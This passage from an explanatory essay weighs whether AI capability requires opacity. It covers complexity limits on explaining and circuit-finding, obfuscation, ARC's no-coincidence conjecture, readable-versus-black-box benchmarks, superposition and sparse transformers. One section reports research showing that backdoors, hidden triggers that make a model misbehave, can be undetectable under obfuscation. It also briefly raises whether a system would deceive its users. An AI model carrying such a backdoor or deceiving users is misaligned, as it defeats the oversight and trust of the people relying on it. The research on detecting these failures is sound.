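These experiments are better evidence about the search than about the task. Wolfram allows that the problems people care about might have solutions without irreducible steps, but observes that the search tends not to find them. That would make opacity a by-product of the learning method. One of his runs suggests that the method matters. When the program started from a uniform grid, tried every possible change and made the best one, it reached its target lifetime by a slow but "mechanical" route. The same method got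 stuck when the task was to learn a numerical function, so it is not a general remedy. The experiments also use small grids, which represent neither the worst case nor typical trained networks, and Wolfram judges them irreducible from their appearance and his wider theory, without a proof.

Writers on AI safety forums have applied the same idea to advanced AI. They compare it to an ecosystem, which has so many interacting parts that no simplified model can predict it in detail. If the comparison holds, running a complex AI system in a complex environment would take the least computing time of any way to find out what it will do there, and studying its internal workings would not be faster.

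Others reply that people rarely need to predict every detail. Nobody can work out the next move of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, without doing about as much computation as the program does. But someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat a human champion. Physicists can likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. According to the forum argument, such coarse predictions are possible but likely to be few and narrow. The disagreement is therefore about particular questions, such as whether a system would deceive its users. Irreducibility in general doesn't settle whether those questions can be answered with little computation.

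At least one kind of question about a network can be answered with less computation than it takes to run the network on many inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. The algorithm calculates the statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before, and it takes less computation than averaging over sample runs to reach the same accuracy. ARC conjectures more generally that an algorithm that exploits a system's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can, which the talk *Low probability estimation* calls the "matching sampling principle". However, the algorithm's advantage holds on average over networks with *random* weights, and the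 weights of trained networks are far from random.

### The cost of questioning a model

Explaining a decision can take much more computation than making it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one kind of model as more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions take less time to answer. The models it compares turn a list of yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The table gives the results for decision diagrams (which include decision trees), for scoring rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, and for neural networks with several layers.

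| Question about a loan decision | Decision diagram | Scoring rule | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

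Every entry except "fast" means that no fast general method exists if standard beliefs in the field are right. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose counterexamples are easy to check. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still, because its hardest problems would apparently remain difficult for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions.

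In every row, questions about neural networks are at least as hard to answer as questions about the other models, which agrees with common opinion. The ranking of the simpler models is less consistent. Finding the smallest reason for a decision is hard even for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. Counting is as hard for a scoring rule as for a network, although Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can approximate the count for scoring rules.

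The results for networks depend on their units being able to imitate logic gates. When inputs are 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and one that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone can therefore build any logical puzzle into a network, so that answering questions about the network means solving the puzzle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case argument. A network trained on loan records, for example, may contain no such puzzle.

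The comparison also measures time relative to the size of the model, which favors the tree. For the lamp with 30 switches, a network with about 30 hidden units can do the same job as a tree with a billion leaves. A method that counts as fast for the tree may have to visit all billion leaves, and in that much time an analyst could test the network on every possible input. Part of the tree's advantage therefore comes from the work already done to write out all the cases.

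*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines how hard it is to determine whether a model can do without one of its inputs and still make all the same decisions, both in the worst case and for a trained system. For models written as compact logic circuits, this problem is coNP-complete. The trained system is a classifier of handwritten digits that sees an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion possible images. The classifier is a decision tree, so each of its leaves covers a range of images that get the same label. Simas could therefore answer the question for every possible image by comparing leaves with one another instead of checking each image.

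The full check showed that the classifier needed 15 of its 16 blocks to reproduce every decision over all possible images, although 11 were enough on 510 test images. An engineer relying on the test images would have removed four blocks that matter. The example shows that a worst-case barrier need not prevent a full check in practice, but this check was possible because of the model's readable structure, which a neural network of the same size would lack.

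### The cost of finding circuits

These questions concern a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study the inside of networks look for *circuits*, small groups of units and connections that carry out one behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find them.

One problem they study is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output by itself. This is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers. It also remains hard if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, under all five definitions of "close" that they tried.

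Finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is a more modest goal, and it is easy. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it. If an analyst switches off a network's 1,000 units one after another, the output is right at first and wrong once every unit is off, so at some step, removing a unit must change the output from right to wrong. The units still on just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. By repeatedly halving the range, the analyst can find such a step in about ten tests. The circuit may include hundreds of units that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs.

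Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit finding. Popular tools remove components one at a time, whenever doing so hardly changes the behaviour. This works well for finding quasi-minimal circuits but poorly for finding the smallest ones. The paper's theorems concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

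Some of that evidence comes from ordinary trained networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that discovered circuits can change substantially when researchers replace the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones, and cites work in which paraphrased prompts had the same effect. One would expect such instability if the tools return somewhat arbitrary solutions to a hard problem. But it could also arise because networks contain several circuits that do the same job, in which case each discovered circuit may correctly describe part of the network.

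### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography provides the clearest proof that a system can work perfectly and be unreadable. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but reveals as little as possible about how. The form that cryptographers consider achievable is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no feasible analysis can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from, even if one is neatly organised and the other is a tangle. The security of these methods rests on unproved assumptions that most cryptographers accept.

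The Alignment Research Center points out that if someone obfuscated a neural network in this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) derives a consequence for defending against backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's formal setting, the attacker has to accept a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender must detect it. Defence is then impossible for any class of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation.

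Obfuscation, however, doesn't support the claim that ability requires opacity. An obfuscator starts from an ordinary program, so if its programmer could read that program, a readable equivalent of the obfuscated version exists. The obfuscated version runs more slowly and can do nothing that the original cannot. Obfuscation does establish that some programs are unreadable for anyone who has only the finished code, but this is a worst-case result about deliberate concealment. Ordinary training isn't designed to conceal anything, and nobody has shown that it produces networks this hard to read.

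### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center is working on the assumption that striking behaviour always has an identifiable reason. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose principle is that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has an explanation. For example, mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π. If 11% of them were 3s, Gowers's principle implies that there would be a reason.

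Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates unrelated to the circuits inside neural networks. Such a circuit maps each string of 3*n* bits to a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

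The case *n* = 10 shows why this is surprising. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none does is roughly e^−1024, which is less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits still have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, which fully explains why it has the property.

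According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, then accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the checker accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. The advice serves as an explanation, and "short" means that its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

The 1% of permitted mistakes matters because a checker that never made any would imply that NP equals coNP, meaning that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most researchers doubt this. The version that allows mistakes remains unproved. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, this version implies much stronger ones.

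The Alignment Research Center is interested in this conjecture because a trained network also has a surprising property: it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights. If every such property has an explanation, so does the success of a language model. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including the worst case, so it is a stronger claim than one about typical networks. But the conjecture is only that the advice exists, and finding it could still take more computation than anyone has.

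That is one reason the group wants to watch networks during training and record each new structure as it appears. The same approach might get around obfuscation, since a record of how a program was built can contain information that is hard to find in the finished code. The code that could regenerate a self-taught program such as AlphaZero is short but very slow to run, so the Alignment Research Center suggests supplementing it with a series of longer programs, each faster than the last. Explanations would then be judged partly by how much computing time they take. The proposal is at an early stage, and its author says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

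Even if the group's research succeeded completely, it would not make networks understandable to a loan applicant or a doctor. The group says it wants explanations that a computer can use, for instance to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, rather than explanations that people can understand. A network could therefore have a short, checkable explanation for everything it does that no person can understand.

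## Benchmark comparisons of readable and black-box models

Worst-case theorems do not show how much accuracy people lose in practice by choosing a readable model. Most measurements of this loss come from tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a named variable, such as age or income. A program learns from rows with known outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new rows. Most of these tables are small enough for researchers to compare dozens of methods on hundreds of them.

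### Trees, boosted trees and additive models

A decision tree for loans might split applicants by whether they earn over $40,000 and then by whether they have ever missed a payment. Each path ends in a group, and the prediction is the share of past borrowers in that group who defaulted. Small trees are easy to read but crude, since everyone in a group gets the same prediction. Trees soon become unreadable as they grow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits its trees to a depth of six splits, or at most 64 groups, because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of splits.

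*Boosting* combines small trees into a much stronger model. A program fits one tree, calculates its errors, fits another tree to those errors, and repeats this hundreds of times or more. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. People can't follow this sum, even though they can read each tree, because a variable such as income may appear in hundreds of trees, combined with different variables each time. Boosting programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM were the default choice for tabular data for about a decade.

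A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each variable a curve of its own and adds up the results:

*g*(expected outcome) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₚ are the variables, β is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. The function *g* puts the outcome on a scale where the variables' contributions can be added. It can leave a house price unchanged, but it usually converts a probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model of loan default starts from β = −2, and its curves give +1.2 for the applicant's debts, +0.3 for age and −0.5 for income. The total is −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of default, and the applicant can see how much each variable contributed.

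The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern GAM, learns its curves by boosting but allows each small tree only one variable. All the trees for age then add up to a single curve that shows their entire effect on the prediction. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of variables, which people can view as coloured maps. EBM and LightGBM both add up boosted trees and differ mainly in how many variables can interact, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of readability on performance.

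### How large the gap is

Several large comparisons have found that readable models lose little or no accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, mostly for tuning, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability for tabular data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets. On almost 70% of them, a readable model was no less accurate than a black-box one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that the statistician David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex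 ones.

These results show that the trade-off does not occur on every dataset, but the gap could still be substantial on some. If 70% of datasets show no loss, about 30% show some, and losing a tenth of predictive power may matter a great deal to a hospital.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap on 51 datasets. It ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A model with a 400-point lead should have the lower error on about ten of every eleven datasets. The table below compares EBM with LightGBM and with RealMLP, the neural network that led the overall ranking in 2025. "Tuned" means the researchers tried about 200 settings for each model and combined the best results. The shortfall is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset was lower than the model's, averaged over all datasets.

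| | EBM (readable) | LightGBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo with default settings | 1202 | 1206 | 1246 |
| Elo when tuned | 1292 | 1532 | 1569 |
| Shortfall when tuned | 14.4% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Training time when tuned, per 1,000 rows | 1,332 s | 417 s | 6,565 s |
| Prediction time when tuned, per 1,000 rows | 0.20 s | 2.64 s | 10.26 s |

With default settings, EBM and LightGBM perform almost equally. Tuning adds 326 points to LightGBM and 90 to EBM, so a study that skips tuning would miss most of the gap. A tuned LightGBM should beat a tuned EBM on about four datasets in five, but the margins are modest. The shortfalls imply that EBM's error is roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's on a typical dataset. On two of the 51 datasets, a version of EBM had the lowest error of any model.

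The tuned EBM took three times as long to train as LightGBM but made predictions 13 times faster. A bank that trains a model once a year and scores applicants all day could save compute by choosing the readable EBM, as long as it accepts the extra errors.

Benchmark designers can also widen or narrow the measured gap between readable and black-box models through their choice of datasets. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks* describes an influential comparison that kept only datasets on which linear models did clearly worse than complex ones, which excludes many of the cases where a simple model does just as well. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and rejected all but 51, for reasons including duplication, tiny size and prediction tasks that nobody would need in practice. How much a count of datasets on which readable models match black boxes can tell us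 therefore depends on how those datasets were chosen.

Readable models also differ from one another in performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods, and no black boxes, on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBM and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) at the top and linear models at the bottom. On the 79 datasets with two categories, EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods overlapped. A researcher who uses linear regression to represent readable models will therefore find a much larger gap between readable and black-box models on numerical outcomes than one who uses EBM.

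Methods that aim for the smallest possible model took longer to train, as the search for small decision trees did. Symbolic regression was so demanding that the researchers had to set a time limit. They call this extra training time an "interpretability tax".

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin is the strongest advocate of readable models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It can require over 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected people's sentences. Yet it appears to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree based on age and criminal history.

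Rudin and colleagues add that comparisons on fixed datasets leave out a major benefit of readability. In real projects, people look at a model, notice problems with the data or the target, correct them and train again. They might see from an odd curve in a GAM that a hospital coded missing measurements as zeros, but miss the same mistake in a boosted model. If so, benchmark gaps overstate how much performance readable models lose in practice. The argument is plausible, but benchmarks on fixed datasets cannot test it.

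One theory explains why simple models often do well. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models frequently fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the near-best models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to Rudin and colleagues, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr showed that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a readable model.

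As a rough illustration, suppose that one in 1,000 of all the models under consideration is nearly as accurate as the best, and that 10,000 of the models are simple. If simplicity is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that no simple model is nearly as accurate as the best is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But if only one model in a billion is that accurate, the chance that any simple model is among them is about 1 in 100,000.

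The conclusion therefore depends on two conditions: good models must be common, and simple models must not be systematically worse than others. Many tabular datasets meet both. Whether a defendant is rearrested, for example, depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it very accurately, and many come about equally close to the best possible accuracy. Rudin and colleagues report that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data, as one would expect if good models are common. But programs that write text vary enormously in quality, and small readable ones have never come close to the best. The theory allows for a readable program that matches the best ones but gives no reason to expect one.

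Dziugaite and colleagues express a model's error as the lowest error that any allowed model can reach, plus the error added by limited data. This formula explains why some studies find a trade-off between readability and accuracy and others don't. In a hypothetical example, suppose the best readable model for a task is wrong in 12% of cases and the best model of any kind in 10%. With a few hundred training records, limited data might add 2 percentage points of error if only readable models are allowed and 6 if all models are, so the readable model is more accurate, with an error of 14% against 16%. With a million records, the added error almost vanishes in both cases, and the readable model is less accurate, with an error of about 12% against 10%.

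Rudin's position is also narrower than the slogan that the trade-off is a myth, since she and her colleagues accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model must be extremely small, and that finding a readable model can be computationally hard. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define a genuine trade-off as a choice in which nobody can have both goods at once and each option is better in some respect. By that standard, choosing between a tuned EBM and LightGBM involves a trade-off if the EBM makes 7% more error. COMPAS did not involve one, since the small tree was at least as accurate and far easier to check.

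### What a sum of curves cannot represent

GAMs have a limit that no amount of data or tuning removes. Suppose that either of two drugs cures a patient, but that they cancel each other out when taken together. The patient recovers if they take exactly one of them, a pattern that logicians call exclusive-or. An additive model gives each patient the score

β + *f*(drug A) + *h*(drug B),

and predicts recovery when the score is above some threshold. Write 1 for taking a drug and 0 for not taking it. The scores of a patient who takes neither drug and a patient who takes both add up to

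2β + *f*(0) + *f*(1) + *h*(0) + *h*(1).

The scores of a patient who takes only A and a patient who takes only B add up to the same total as the scores of a patient who takes neither and a patient who takes both. Correct predictions would require the first two scores to be above the threshold and the other two below it, which would make the totals unequal. So no choice of curves works. A single term for the pair, which stores one value for each of the four combinations, solves the problem.

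Milder versions of this pattern occur in real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested EBM with and without pair terms on six datasets. One dataset records bicycle rentals, which presumably follow different hourly patterns on working days and weekends. Adding pair terms reduced EBM's typical error on this dataset from about 100 rentals to 49. Pair terms made almost no difference on three classification tasks, such as predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*.

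The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of variables. A table with 20 variables has 190 pairs, so a program can test them all and keep the few that matter. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and 306,936 pairs. A person looking at one coloured map per second would need three and a half days without a break to see them all. Pair terms would also not be enough to recognise a handwritten digit reliably, because a stroke consists of many pixels and may appear anywhere in the image. There would be about 80 million terms for three pixels at a time.

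This is a limit of additive models, not of readable models in general. No additive model can predict whether the lamp that lights when an odd number of 30 switches are on will be lit, unless it has a term that covers all 30, yet a person can follow the lamp's decision diagram. Images are difficult because nobody has found a comparably compact form for them.

### Whether people can follow the readable models

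Benchmarks generally classify a model as readable because of its type, without checking whether anyone can read it. In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They measured whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important variable, and asked how well people felt they understood it. They found black-box models about as explainable as the supposedly readable ones. They suggest that readable models have weaknesses of their own and that extra information about a model can confuse people.

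This finding undermines the habit of ranking models by type, but it doesn't show that black boxes are transparent. Someone can learn to predict a colleague's decisions without knowing the reasons for them. The tests also involved people who use a model to make decisions, whereas a trained auditor with a week to study the model could probably learn much more from a GAM than from a thousand trees.

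Koike argues that modern GAMs can be hard to audit because the curves and maps they learn are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. His alternative, BAM, uses only smooth hills and valleys, each depending on two variables. With 15 of these, its error on the bicycle data was 66 rentals, lower than that of EBM without pair terms but a third higher than that of EBM with them. So even among models generally considered readable, a stricter standard of readability can reduce accuracy, and the size of the measured gap between readable and black-box models depends on which standard the researcher adopts.

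### Foundation models for tables

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally have no advantage on tables. The evidence supported them then, but tabular foundation models have since changed that. Developers train such a network once, on artificial tables that a program generates from random chains of cause and effect, which in effect teaches it a general method for learning from tables. To use it on a real table, a person feeds in all the rows with known outcomes together with the new rows, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights.

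Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, report that a single pass of their model beats every other model on TabArena, including tuned and combined ones. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* lists ratings as of June 2026 of 1673 for TabPFN-3, 1433 for the best boosted trees, 1272 for EBM and 962 for linear models. TabPFN-3 therefore leads EBM by 401 points, while the best single model a year earlier led it by 277. At these ratings, TabPFN-3 should have lower error than EBM on ten datasets out of eleven, compared with about five out of six for the 2025 leader. Ratings shift when new models join a list, so the comparison between years is approximate, but the gap has clearly widened.

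It has probably grown further since June. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by the series' developer, Prior Labs, describes a model with 220 million adjustable numbers, about four times as many as its predecessor. The new model's strongest version beat the best model of any other type in 96% of comparisons on TabArena.

TabArena covers only tables where new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark that includes predictions for later dates and for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Earlier foundation models did worse on it than well-tuned conventional models. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but combinations of ordinary neural networks still do best on large tables and on those with new groups or later dates. These results don't favor GAMs, because the models that beat the foundation models are also black boxes.

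Part of the new gap comes from prior training rather than opacity. EBM is trained from scratch on every table, whereas a foundation model has already been trained at length. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained theirs, described in *TabAbax*, for roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours, and their training schedule implies tens of millions of artificial tables. A fairer comparison would use a readable model that could draw on the same training.

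Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) built something close to that in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. Their method, TabDistill, uses distillation, in which one model helps train another. It gives a table to a foundation model and hides different combinations of variables to find which ones jointly affect the predictions. It repeats this for every row, counts which combinations appear most often, and passes the top few to an EBM as extra terms. The finished EBM runs without the foundation model, and people can read it like any other GAM.

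Jia and colleagues ranked six models by their error on a collection of small tables with numerical outcomes, where 1 is the best rank. The foundation model had an average rank of 1.63, the distilled EBM 2.26 and the boosted trees of XGBoost 3.30. A single decision tree came last with 4.78. The readable EBM thus ranked better than the black-box XGBoost and fairly close to the black-box foundation model. Ranks do not measure how large the differences in error are, and all the tables had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten variables. With nine variables there are only 36 pairs and 84 triples to choose from, so these results do not establish that distillation would work as well on a table with hundreds of columns.

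TabDistill also transfers only the choice of terms. The EBM still learns the shape of every curve from the small table, so a method that transferred more of the foundation model's knowledge might do better. The result already shows that people can use an opaque learner to produce a readable model. A doctor can understand a risk score by reading it, without understanding the system that helped build it.

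Foundation models may also be less opaque than their size suggests. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that examined the inner workings of several and found that different designs reach similar accuracy and end with a simple step. In that step, the network compares the new row with the known rows and bases its prediction on the outcomes of the most similar ones. People can follow this, but the measure of similarity comes from the earlier layers, which remain opaque.

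### From tables to flexible ability

Compute rarely limits accuracy on tables of named variables, so they are a poor test of the argument that limited compute forces systems to be opaque. With default settings, EBM trains in about five seconds per 1,000 rows. The amount of data or the information in the columns usually limits accuracy instead, and a simple model has natural advantages in those conditions.

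People have also done much of the work before the learning starts. A column called "number of previous strokes" exists because doctors examined patients, recognised an illness and agreed on a definition. A GAM that uses this column does not have to learn to do any of this. A short list of readable rules could identify birds from columns such as "length of beak" and "colour of wings", but something has to measure the beaks and wings in a photograph first, and the strongest known systems for that are neural networks. INSEAD Knowledge, which otherwise favours readable models, accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for some image tasks and for generative AI such as ChatGPT.

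Rudin and colleagues dispute this for images. They point to neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training examples, and that match ordinary networks in accuracy. A person can look at the comparison and judge whether it makes sense. But Rudin and colleagues also say that the definition of interpretability changes for such data, and they distinguish models that people can follow in full from those they can follow only in part. The image networks belong to the second group, because the layers that determine what counts as similar are as hard to read as those in any other network. Their accuracy is evidence that a model can be made partly readable with little loss of accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the evidence from tables supports.

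The tabular studies refute the strongest claim about opacity as a claim about every task, since readable models sometimes match or beat every black box on a real table. They provide much less evidence about systems that must handle many kinds of task. Foundation models are the most flexible systems in these benchmarks, because one network can handle any table of a suitable size, and readable models trail them by the most. That fits the view that general ability is harder to make readable than skill at one narrow task, but the advantage of pretraining could also explain it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing readable and opaque versions of one flexible system with equal training, which some researchers have begun to do with language models.

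## Experiments that train language models to be readable

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Its training data has no named columns such as "age" or "income", so it has to learn useful concepts as well as the rules for using them. Ordinary training stores those concepts in a form that people can't read. A widely studied explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. If that is the cause, researchers should be able to make a model more readable by giving its concepts more room, and they can measure how this affects its capability for a given amount of compute.

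### Five concepts in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One network compresses five features of differing importance into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all five. When the features are usually active, the trained network gives the two most important ones a number each and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four of them, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

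To see how two numbers can hold five concepts, treat each concept as an arrow of length 1. The network adds up the arrows of the active concepts and stores the end point of the sum, which takes two numbers. It then tests for each concept by projection, which measures how far the sum extends in that concept's direction. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, so the network subtracts 0.31 from every projection and sets negative results to zero. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the formula for the whole network as

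output = max(0, WᵀW*x* + *b*),

where *x* lists the five features, the columns of W are the arrows, and *b* is the correction, here −0.31. The table follows two cases through this calculation.

| Direction of the concept | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections when only 0° is active | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projections when 0° and 144° are active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
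| Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is active, the output is right except for its size, which later layers can correct. When the concepts at 0° and 144° are both active, their arrows partly cancel and leave a shorter arrow pointing to 72°. The output then shows only the concept at 72°, which isn't active, and misses the two that are. This happens for five of the ten possible pairs, those whose arrows aren't neighbours.

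Whether these errors matter depends on how often concepts are active together. If each of the five concepts is active half the time, independently of the others, at least two are active in 81% of cases, and packing is a bad idea. If each is active one time in ten, that falls to 8%, and at one time in a hundred it falls to about 0.1%. A network that didn't pack concepts would avoid these errors, but it could represent only two of the five. Packing is therefore better when concepts are rarely active together. This is true of most concepts in text; for example, few sentences mention both a violin and a tax return.

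The first of the two stored numbers is hard to interpret on its own because it responds to all five concepts, and it is 0.31 both when the concept at 72° is active and when the one at 288° is. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary networks are noisy approximations of much larger networks in which every concept has its own unit. They also warn that it is very unclear how far results from such small networks apply to real ones.

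### Calculating with packed concepts

A network also has to calculate with its concepts, and it can do that in packed form too. For example, a network with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs might have to determine, for each of the 499,500 pairs, whether both inputs are active. The readable solution gives each pair its own neuron, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a much smaller network for the same task. Each neuron connects to a small random set of inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are. A later step checks whether inputs A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons whose sets contain both. A neuron with 20 inputs contributes to the answers for 190 pairs, so it has no meaning of its own. The averages are inexact, but the errors stay small as long as few inputs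 are active at once. The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough network with random weights already supports this kind of calculation, so training may start from a packed solution instead of having to discover one.

If another layer is to use the answers, they must also be in packed form. For that case, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, although they could store exponentially many. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 neurons could compute at most about 7.5 million features. They also describe a network that comes close to the limit. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so the number of weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a network can compute.

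The interpretability tax on the readable solution depends on whether the hardware skips zeros. For 1,000 inputs, the solution needs 499,500 neurons, but each has only two connections, so the network has just 999,000 nonzero weights. Written out as a full grid with a weight from every input to every neuron, it has 499.5 million entries, of which 99.8% are zeros. A machine that skips the zeros needs little compute to run the network, while one that multiplies by every zero uses about 500 times as much compute as necessary.

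### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train readable networks of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. A transformer alternates layers of ordinary neurons with layers of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

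Training works as usual, except that after each adjustment of the weights, the program keeps the largest ones in each grid and sets the others to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The researchers can then widen the network without adding nonzero weights, which provides more neurons to represent concepts while leaving each neuron with only a few connections. A milder rule limits activity to about a quarter of the units at a time.

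To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 when every unit outside the circuit is frozen at its average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary "dense" model that was equally good at predicting code in general.

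The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the position of the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron from that position to the end of the text.
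4. A positive value there makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The four components involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly find the mechanism by tracing them. Other circuits are messier. The one that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two involves components with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues left further parts of it out of their account. Studying each of three circuits by hand took them about a day of a researcher's time.

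The bracket circuit provided the best test of whether Gao and colleagues had understood their model. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause an error. They tested the complete model on long lists and found the predicted error, which nobody had noticed before. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

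Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a developer who insists on readability would be 13 to 20 years behind developers of dense models.

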